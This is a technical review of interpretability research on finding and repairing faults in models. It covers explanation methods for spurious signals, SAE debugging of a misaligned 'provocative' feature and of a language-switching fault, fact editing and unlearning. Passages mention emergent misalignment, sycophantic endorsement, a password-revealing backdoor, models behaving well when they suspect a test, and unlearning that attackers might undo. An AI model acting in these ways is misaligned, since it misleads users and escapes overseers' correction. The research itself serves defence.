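### Three explanation methods and a hidden shortcut

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of image classifiers do this. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag visible in some images. The tag is a *spurious signal*, a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but has no real connection to it.

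The researchers trained models on hand X-rays sorted by age group, knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of dog breeds. In each contaminated training set, they added one of three signals to the images of one class: a small text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. If the model then assigned more than 85% of these images to the signal's class, they called it spurious. A model counted as normal only if this rate stayed below 10% for all three signals.

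They then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was input attribution, using plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network. The second was a concept score called TCAV. The user collects images that show a concept, a linear classifier finds a direction for it in the model's activations, and the score measures how sensitive the model's output for a class is to that direction. The third was a ranking of training images by influence.

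Three measures compare the resulting explanations:

| Measure | Explanations compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The spurious model's, for images with the signal, and an ideal one that highlights only the signal | The method finds a signal the user already suspects |
| Cause for concern | The spurious model's and the normal model's, for images *without* the signal | The spurious model looks normal |
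| False alarm | The normal model's and the spurious model's, for images *with* the signal | The normal model looks spurious |

The second measure represents the engineer's situation, since someone who doesn't know about the tag may well look only at images without one.

For heat maps, the researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity. They count values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for hand X-rays, where "gradient methods" covers the three other than guided backpropagation:

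| Measure | Tag, gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

All the methods could highlight a tag that the researchers knew about, but none could do the same for the blur. Guided backpropagation looks best on the first row, but its maps for the tag look much the same whichever model they come from. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that methods of this type hardly depend on a network's higher layers, which would explain this. The maps for normal models also often highlighted the tag, even though those models ignored it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it.

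The second row doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that heat maps give no warning of an unknown tag. On their scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the spurious and normal models' maps are only weakly similar. This difference may still not help an engineer, who has no normal model for comparison, and two normal models might differ just as much.

When the researchers supplied the tag, stripes and blur as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only parts of the hand that a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist, the scores did not distinguish spurious models from normal ones. A method that finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments picked out the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

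Ranking training images worked for all three signals, including blur, so long as the test image contained the signal. The top-ranked images then contained it more often if the model was spurious. Another common check measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the same class as the test image. But this share rose in spurious models, so a user who took a high share as a sign that the model was sound would have trusted the worse model more.

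### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Each participant saw either one type of explanation or only the model's predictions, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The table gives the median ratings.

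| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the signals and had TCAV scores rejected the spurious models. The explanations slightly helped people who didn't know about the signals. Those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave spurious models a 3 and normal ones a 4, while those with only predictions gave both a 4. But a 3 is a neutral rating, and people can vaguely doubt a model without knowing what is wrong with it.

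The methods did better with a known signal because the user has to make choices that only someone who suspects the signal would make, so the method only has to confirm a hypothesis they already have. For heat maps and training examples, the user has to pick an image with the tag. For heat maps, they also have to explain the output for the class that the tag predicts. For TCAV, they have to name the tag as a concept and collect images of it.

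### A classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion by asking instead whether explanations contain any information about an unknown signal, even if people can't see it. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones on images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart, using explanations from 70 models of each kind. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 60 models, so guessing gives 0.5.

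The hardest images did not contain the signal and belonged to classes unconnected with it. The table shows the range of scores across the three signals on the two sets of shapes.

| Explanation | dSprites, all images | dSprites, hardest images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.59–0.69 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.62–0.84 |
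| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.56–0.64 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier almost always recognised a spurious model from the heat map of an image unrelated to the signal. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see nothing suspicious in these maps.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. In a toy task, they found that heat maps of pure noise got a "known signal" score of 0.965, compared with 1 for perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on the images and the set-up. A score on which guessing always gives 0.5 is easier to interpret.

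The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cardozo and colleagues trained their classifier on 70 models that all had the same fault, although they call the signal unknown. An engineer with that many labelled examples of a fault would not need to discover it. Like a successful probe, the result shows that the information is present and that a trained classifier can read it. A test closer to debugging would train the classifier on models with squares and stripes, then apply it to models that rely on noise.

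### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a user who was in despair and drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

When researchers at Anthropic generated descriptions of the model's activations, Russian came up before the user had mentioned vodka, the obvious suspect. At the word "next", the message was described as text that "opens with Russian", and at "sitting" as "broken English, likely translated from Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature for Russia, which promotes words such as "Moscow", also became active at "next".

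Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word wasn't necessary for the fault. They also examined five transcripts, with replies in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the reply's language long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

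The researchers suspected that the model had become so attentive to users' native languages because of faulty training pairs, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. A model trained on such pairs can predict the reply's language only from traces of translation in the prompt, so training rewards it for guessing where the user comes from. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

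The description narrowed the search. A developer who suspected "vodka" might have looked for texts about Russia or drinking. The idea that the model took the message for a translation pointed instead to a mismatch between the two halves of a training example, which a simple language check can find.

Each step rests on a different kind of evidence. The champagne test is a causal experiment, but it only rules out one word as the trigger. To test whether awkward English was the trigger, someone could rewrite the message in fluent English with the same content and see if the model still switches. The early mentions of Russian, though repeated across tokens, could mean either "this user is Russian" or "the reply will be in Russian". Finding the faulty pairs makes the account much more plausible, but localising the fault to them would require removing them and retraining, as with other influential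 training examples.

A description doesn't have to be reliable to be useful in debugging, because researchers can check it against the data. If this description had been a confabulation, they would have found nothing and lost some time. An auditor who uses a description as evidence of what a model secretly believes has no similar check.

### Whether the description was needed

Karvonen and colleagues question how much the descriptions contributed. They summarised the behaviour in four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, leaving out the causes, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at the cause. In the language-switching case, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the faulty translated data first in 9 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.5 ranked it first in 3 of 10 attempts and in its top three in 6.

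This is fair evidence that a developer could have thought of the cause without looking inside the model. The guessers had a slight advantage, though, because people who knew the answer wrote the summaries. A developer would also still have to narrow down the five guesses, and Karvonen and colleagues argue that telling good hypotheses from bad ones is the more important skill. The descriptions helped with this by showing Russian before "vodka".

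In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 kept giving 48 as the answer to a maths problem even though its own reasoning kept arriving at 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected that the model had memorised the problem with a wrong answer before they used the tool's descriptions to investigate.

A more direct approach is to track where behaviours come from during training. *DebugLM* (2026) argues that existing attribution methods can't reliably trace a fault through the several stages of modern training, and proposes tagging each data source so that developers can trace a behaviour to a dataset and a stage. In the language case, a tag could have led developers straight to the right dataset, but someone would still have had to notice what was wrong with it, because a Russian reply looks normal until a reader compares it with its English prompt.

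### One feature behind two faults

OpenAI has used sparse autoencoder features to debug misbehaving models. In its earlier method, it compared a model before and after harmful training, picked the features whose activity had changed most, and steered with each one to see whether it affected the behaviour. This method requires two versions of the model, and the features that change most may not be the ones causing the fault.

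Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, need only the faulty model to choose the features. They find prompts to which it sometimes replies badly and sometimes well, then estimate how much each feature favours the bad reply. For one reply and one token of the prompt, the score is

*δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)*

Here *a* is the activation, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, *d* is the feature's direction, and *g* is the gradient of the loss on the reply with respect to the activation. The loss is high when the reply is improbable. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature's strength returned to its average. It is the same first-order approximation as gradient times input, applied to a feature instead of a token. Like gradient times input, it is inaccurate when the slope changes between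 the actual strength and the average.

Suppose a feature is 2 above its average. If *g·d* is −0.5 for the bad reply, the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so returning the feature to its average would make that reply less likely. If *g·d* is 0.1 for the good reply, the score is −0.2. The difference, 1.2, measures how much the feature favours the bad reply over the good one. The researchers average these differences over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of replies. Their autoencoder has about 2 million features, so testing each one separately would take too much compute.

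They tried this on two faults. One model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. From 35 pairs of replies for the first and 148 for the second, they selected the 100 features with the highest scores. They then suppressed each feature in the faulty model and strengthened it in a separate, well-behaved one, and GPT-5 graded the replies. In both cases, this set contained more features that changed the behaviour than the set of 100 features whose activity differed most between the two models.

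The same feature ranked first for both faults. It also had the strongest effect when added to a well-behaved model, increasing misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. These steering results are good causal evidence that the feature can produce either fault. The pairs of replies were enough to find it without guessing in advance what it represented.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature, but the evidence for this name is mixed. The words most closely associated with its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". GPT-5 described the texts that activate the feature most as long political arguments, and the replies produced by steering with it as aggressive and incendiary. The feature might represent provocation, political anger or exaggerated language in general. Endorsing a user's beliefs isn't obviously provocative, so exaggeration may fit the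 second fault better. Testing the feature on calm political arguments and wildly enthusiastic restaurant reviews would help to separate these descriptions.

Other OpenAI work on emergent misalignment points to different features. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a "misaligned persona" feature controls the effect. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features that weakened most after training on bad advice, and finds that several of them relate to helpful assistants and contribute to good behaviour. All of these could play a part. A developer who stopped at the first feature with a large effect would have an incomplete account of the fault, and might expect too much from trying to edit it out.

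### Predicting where a fault will recur

After finding a cause, a developer wants to know what else will trigger the fault. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help with this for natural faults, such as Gemma's mistake about the random numbers. Their automated pipeline finds unexpected behaviour in replies to mostly real user prompts, edits the prompts, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new replies.

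A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Half of the edits had changed it by at least 50 points and half by no more than 15. In some runs, Opus could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either Gemma or a smaller Qwen model. The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

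The tools' output changed Opus's answers, but it misled Opus about as much as it helped. The output nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, without connecting them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

The same tools had been useful in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a planted flaw tends to show up as something absent from the prompt, such as the secret word in a game of Taboo. Natural faults are usually caused by ordinary parts of the prompt, such as a parameter's name, which are hard to pick out among everything else the model represents. The language-switching fault was natural too, but it resembled a planted flaw because "Russian" appeared in the descriptions but not in the user's message,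 which may be why the descriptions were so helpful there.

The researchers did not allow steering or activation patching, because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. Their result therefore shows a limit of reading activations, not of causal methods.

Training worked better than the tools. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the results of earlier experiments, and both became about as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour. The models don't seem to have done this by drawing on their internal states, because in a separate comparison, a different model trained on the same results predicted just as well.

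For many faults, prediction isn't necessary because a developer can run the experiments. A full investigation, with 10 to 15 edited prompts, cost about $2 in fees for the investigating model. Tools that read activations matter more when no edit isolates the suspected cause, for instance when a model may have behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard these tools' failure on faults that can be checked as a bad sign for their use on faults that can't.

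## Repair: whether knowing the place helps to change a model

The obvious way to repair a fault in a model is to find the part responsible and change it. Researchers have tested this approach most thoroughly on single facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, because facts are easy to state and check.

### Causal tracing and ROME

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for locating facts and another for changing them. The first, *causal tracing*, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" makes that answer much less likely. The researchers then restore the clean activation at one layer and one token at a time, and measure how much of the probability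 of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

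Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, changes one of those MLPs. The last step in an MLP multiplies a list of numbers *k* by a matrix *W*. ROME treats *W* as a memory, in which *k* is a key that stands for the subject and *Wk* is what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, a researcher does the following:

1. Find the key *k* by averaging the MLP's internal values at the last token of "Space Needle" over several short contexts.
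2. Search for an output *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix so that *k* now leads to *v*:

*new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

Here *C* measures how keys vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives *Wk + (v − Wk) = v*, as intended. For another subject with key *k′*, the output shifts by *v − Wk* times the ratio *(kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*. If the two keys have little in common and the ratio is 0.05, the other subject's output shifts by only 5% of *v − Wk*.

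Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of false facts. They checked whether the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original one, whether this held when they rephrased the prompt, and whether the model kept the right answer for similar subjects.

| Method (GPT-2 XL) | New answer preferred | Preferred after rephrasing | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
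| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit stating that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, while its account of another physicist stayed the same. But the edits work in only one direction, so an edit that changes the Space Needle's location doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

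The researchers also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest effects, and they took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. Their argument assumes that the layer where tracing finds a fact is the best layer to edit. Barez and colleagues still rely on this assumption in a hypothetical example from 2026, in which a developer removes a password-revealing backdoor by tracing that one association and editing the layer with the largest effect.

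### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing agreed when averaged over many facts. Tracing could pick out the middle layers on average and still be useless for deciding where to edit a particular fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared the two fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and the related method MEMIT usually make their edits.

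For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at several layers. They also edited the fact with ROME at each of these layers and measured how far the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. If the assumption were right, edits would work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the two measures was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero.

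They then used regression to measure how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These two figures somewhat overstate the case. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% must come from edits failing at the last layer. That leaves very little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when the researchers scored edits on rephrased prompts and similar subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset and another way of locating facts.

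They also tried to make editing more like tracing. Besides inserting a false answer, they erased the true answer, strengthened it, or trained the model to give whatever answer it had produced under noise. In a fifth version, called fact forcing, the model had to give the true answer even though noise obscured the subject. They made each kind of edit with ROME, with MEMIT, and with fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Although much of the variation remained unexplained, the tracing results never accounted for more than another 3.2 percentage points.

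The clearest positive relationship appeared with fine-tuning for fact forcing, which has the same noisy input and the same target as tracing. Even there, tracing added only about 3 points, and getting a model to recognise the Space Needle through random noise has little practical use. The result for erasing facts matters more for safety, because a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model might reasonably start by tracing where it is stored.

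Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some of them happen to do so. An edit to a different layer can then override the stored fact. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to a running total. If layers 16 to 20 add 3 to the score for "Seattle" and an edit at layer 6 adds 8 to the score for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", even though the edit did not change layers 16 to 20.

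Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, citing evidence that layers can be swapped with little harm. If so, it isn't surprising that tracing a particular fact doesn't help in choosing among those layers. Hase and colleagues are less sure, citing other evidence that swapping layers badly damages a model, and they leave the question open.

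Their other explanation is that tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing requires knowing which weights to change so that the model gives a different answer. Tracing can therefore validly localise a fact without showing which weights to edit. It did help to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. Some later work skips tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at its editing software's default layer.

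### Edits at random locations

Researchers also argue in the opposite direction, concluding that a behaviour is located in a part of the model because changing that part changed the behaviour as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads.

The test starts from an earlier method called inference-time intervention, which trains a probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones, picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and adds a "truthful" direction to the output of each. This made the model more truthful. The 2025 test applied the same method to 16 random heads, and repeated this with 16 different random sets. The method then worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. This looks like a proper control, and the difference was far too large to be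 due to chance.

But the control is flawed because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the directions. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its direction will also be noisy, so the random heads may have failed because they received bad edits. A fair comparison needs the best available edit at each location.

To find it, the researchers trained the edits directly. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one true and one false, and adjusted the edit to make the true answer more likely relative to the false one, up to a set margin. The edit changes the running total after a layer like this:

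*new total = old total + (a·o) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads)*

Here *o* contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, *a* determines how strong the edit is for a given input, *b_h* is what the edit adds to head *h*, and *W_h* is the matrix that head normally uses to write to the running total. Setting *b_h* to zero for all but the chosen heads confines the edit to them. For comparison, the paper also allows edits to all 1,024 heads, which it treats as tuning the full model. A judge model scored the answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, so that a model couldn't do well by giving noncommittal answers.

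With trained edits, the 16 heads chosen by probes did about as well as the full model, but 16 random heads often did just as well. The success of the chosen heads is therefore not good evidence that truthfulness is located in them. The researchers then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched the full model on their own, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

A successful edit shows that changing a certain place in a model can change a behaviour. It shows that the place is special only if the edit works better there than elsewhere. Some uses require more evidence. For example, someone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads also has to know that the model can't change its truthfulness without those heads.

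The experiment doesn't show that location is irrelevant, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short of the full model. The edits are also less local than they sound, because the strength of an edit written through the chosen heads can depend on the outputs of every head in the layer. A search that rewards only the right output may also find pathways that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues found when they patched single directions. The researchers tested only one behaviour in one fairly small model, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that the inference is unsafe.

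### Editing where the model looks a fact up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing, but argue that a better kind of localisation does help. Earlier work suggests that models recall a fact in two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, MLPs *look up* the athlete's sport and add it to the activations for that name. Later components *extract* the sport and turn it into an answer. A method that measures only effects on the output may favour the extraction stage, and changing only that stage leaves the fact stored in the model.

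To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. This method doesn't work for facts with many possible answers, so for those they used path patching to find the components that directly affect the answer, and then found the MLPs that act through those components.

The researchers edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by fine-tuning only chosen components. For example, they changed an athlete's sport from basketball to baseball. They chose the components by tracing, by lookup or at random, and each set had the same number of parameters. Every version could learn the new answer to the training prompt, so the researchers used harder tests.

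- **Another format.** They asked about the edited athletes in multiple-choice questions. Only the models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer to a meaningful extent, beating the others by more than 40%.
- **Relearning.** They retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes, then asked about the other half. Since one athlete's sport says little about another's, a model that recovers those answers probably never lost them. Models edited by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for the lookup edits.
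- **Probes.** After edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the original sport in the early layers with nearly 100% accuracy. After lookup edits, they read it much less often.

The probe result is the weakest of the three, because the researchers had used probes to choose which layers to edit. The other two tests don't have this problem. Editing the lookup layers also worked better than editing random MLPs or all of them, so the advantage doesn't come only from leaving the attention layers unedited. But the advantage was small when the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, and the relearning test was informative for only one of their tasks. In the others, all the edited models relearned the facts too easily or hardly at all.

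These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured whether an edit produces the new answer, which edits at many layers can do. Guo and colleagues measured whether the old answer is gone, and that depends on where the edit is made. The difference may not matter to someone correcting an outdated fact, but it should matter a great deal to someone removing instructions for making a toxin, because an attacker will try other phrasings and may retrain the model.

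Guo and colleagues also needed more than a list of components with large effects. They started from an account of what each stage does and chose the layers that put the sport into the activations. This is a rough kind of identification. Unlike tracing alone, it distinguishes recalling the sport from reporting it, though without establishing what any single direction represents.

Much of the disagreement about where models keep knowledge comes from treating three questions as one: where a probe can read a fact, where changing activations alters the answer, and where changing weights has a lasting effect on the answer. These questions can have different answers. Barez and colleagues report that newer editors such as AlphaEdit and CrispEdit do much less damage to models' general abilities than ROME and MEMIT did. Those improvements came from a better understanding of how activations represent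 knowledge, not from better tracing.

### Choosing what to remove by its meaning

For some faults, the developer can't choose a repair without knowing what the model's parts represent. Suppose a model refuses to discuss museum swords, and removing either of two directions stops the refusals. One direction represents "mentions weapons" and the other "harmful request", so removing the second would also disable a safeguard. If the developer only has prompts about museum swords to test with, both repairs look equally good.

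Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, designed a method called SHIFT for this kind of situation. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies, on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting either profession or gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%.

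The usual remedy is to retrain on data that separates the two properties. SHIFT does without such data:

1. Break the activations of the underlying language model, Pythia-70M, into sparse autoencoder features.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the original data, and keep those with large effects. This left 67 features.
3. Have a person inspect each feature by reading the passages where it is most active and the words it makes more or less likely, and decide whether it is relevant to the profession.
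4. Set the irrelevant features to zero. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
5. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still switched off.

Step 2 is localisation and step 3 is identification. The researchers compared the result with several alternatives, three of which, unlike SHIFT, used labels from the balanced set. In the table, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy on profession for any combination of gender and profession. If a classifier doesn't use gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time.

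| Method | Used balanced labels | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | No | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier that sees only similarity to chosen concepts | No | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | No | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | No | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removing the 55 neurons that most affect gender accuracy | Yes | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
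| Removing the 55 features that most affect gender accuracy | Yes | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Training on the balanced set | Yes | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on the balanced set. Choosing features by a person's judgement of what they represent worked as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender accuracy, and better for the worst group. The researchers wanted to try the same procedure with neurons, but gave up because almost none made sense to them.

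The last two rows also show that identifying features by interpreting them is worth the effort when a developer has no labelled examples of male nurses and female professors. With such examples, the developer could find the gender features by their effects, without interpreting any of them, or could simply retrain the classifier.

The person's task was fairly easy, because they only had to decide whether each feature concerned the job, not describe it exactly. They also had evidence beyond the classifier's training data, because they read passages from a large general collection of text. Such a collection presumably mentions plenty of male nurses, which makes it easier to tell a feature for women from a feature for nursing.

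### When a feature has the wrong label

Suppose a classifier's score is 2*g* + *p*, where *g* is +1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and *p* is +1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor. The classifier predicts "nurse" when the score is positive. The developer wants to remove the gender feature, but might confuse it with the profession feature.

| Biography | Original: 2*g* + *p* | Right label, gender removed: *p* | Wrong label, profession removed: 2*g* |
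|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Male professor | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Male nurse | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Female professor | +1 | −1 | +2 |

All three versions are right about every female nurse and male professor, the only people in the training data. If the label is wrong, the developer removes the only part of the classifier that tracked the profession, and no test on the available data reveals the mistake. Marks and colleagues could check their labels because they had kept a balanced set for testing, which a developer who really needs SHIFT does not have.

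If a person overlooks even one gender feature, the classifier can still use it. Retraining on the original data may then make the classifier rely on that feature more, since gender predicts every label in that data. This can't have happened much in the experiment, because the match with gender fell further after retraining, from 54.0% to 52.0%.

Features involved in the faults that worry overseers most would be much harder to label correctly. A feature for truth and a feature for what well-informed people believe would be active on nearly the same passages, so the person labelling them would have the same trouble telling them apart as someone training a truth probe.

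SHIFT can also miss gender information that no feature captures. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in activations unexplained, and nobody can inspect this remainder feature by feature. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) rebuilt the circuit for the same task with two other autoencoders, one fine-tuned to capture rarer concepts. Its diagrams of both circuits still show the unexplained remainder affecting the classifier.

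PISCES, a more recent method that Barez and colleagues describe, uses labelled features to edit a language model's weights permanently. It collects the features whose labels match an unwanted concept, finds the columns of the MLPs' output matrices that activate those features, and rewrites the columns with the features reversed. The edited models answer questions about the erased concept at close to chance level and keep their general abilities. But the method depends on accurate labels. If a feature labelled "equipment for building atomic bombs" represents military equipment in general, the edit will also remove information about tanks in museums. That mistake would show up in ordinary use. An overlooked feature is more dangerous, because the model may still produce information about the concept in response to unusual prompts. Retraining the edited model on part of the erased material, as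 Guo and colleagues did with athletes, is one way to find out how much of the rest remains.
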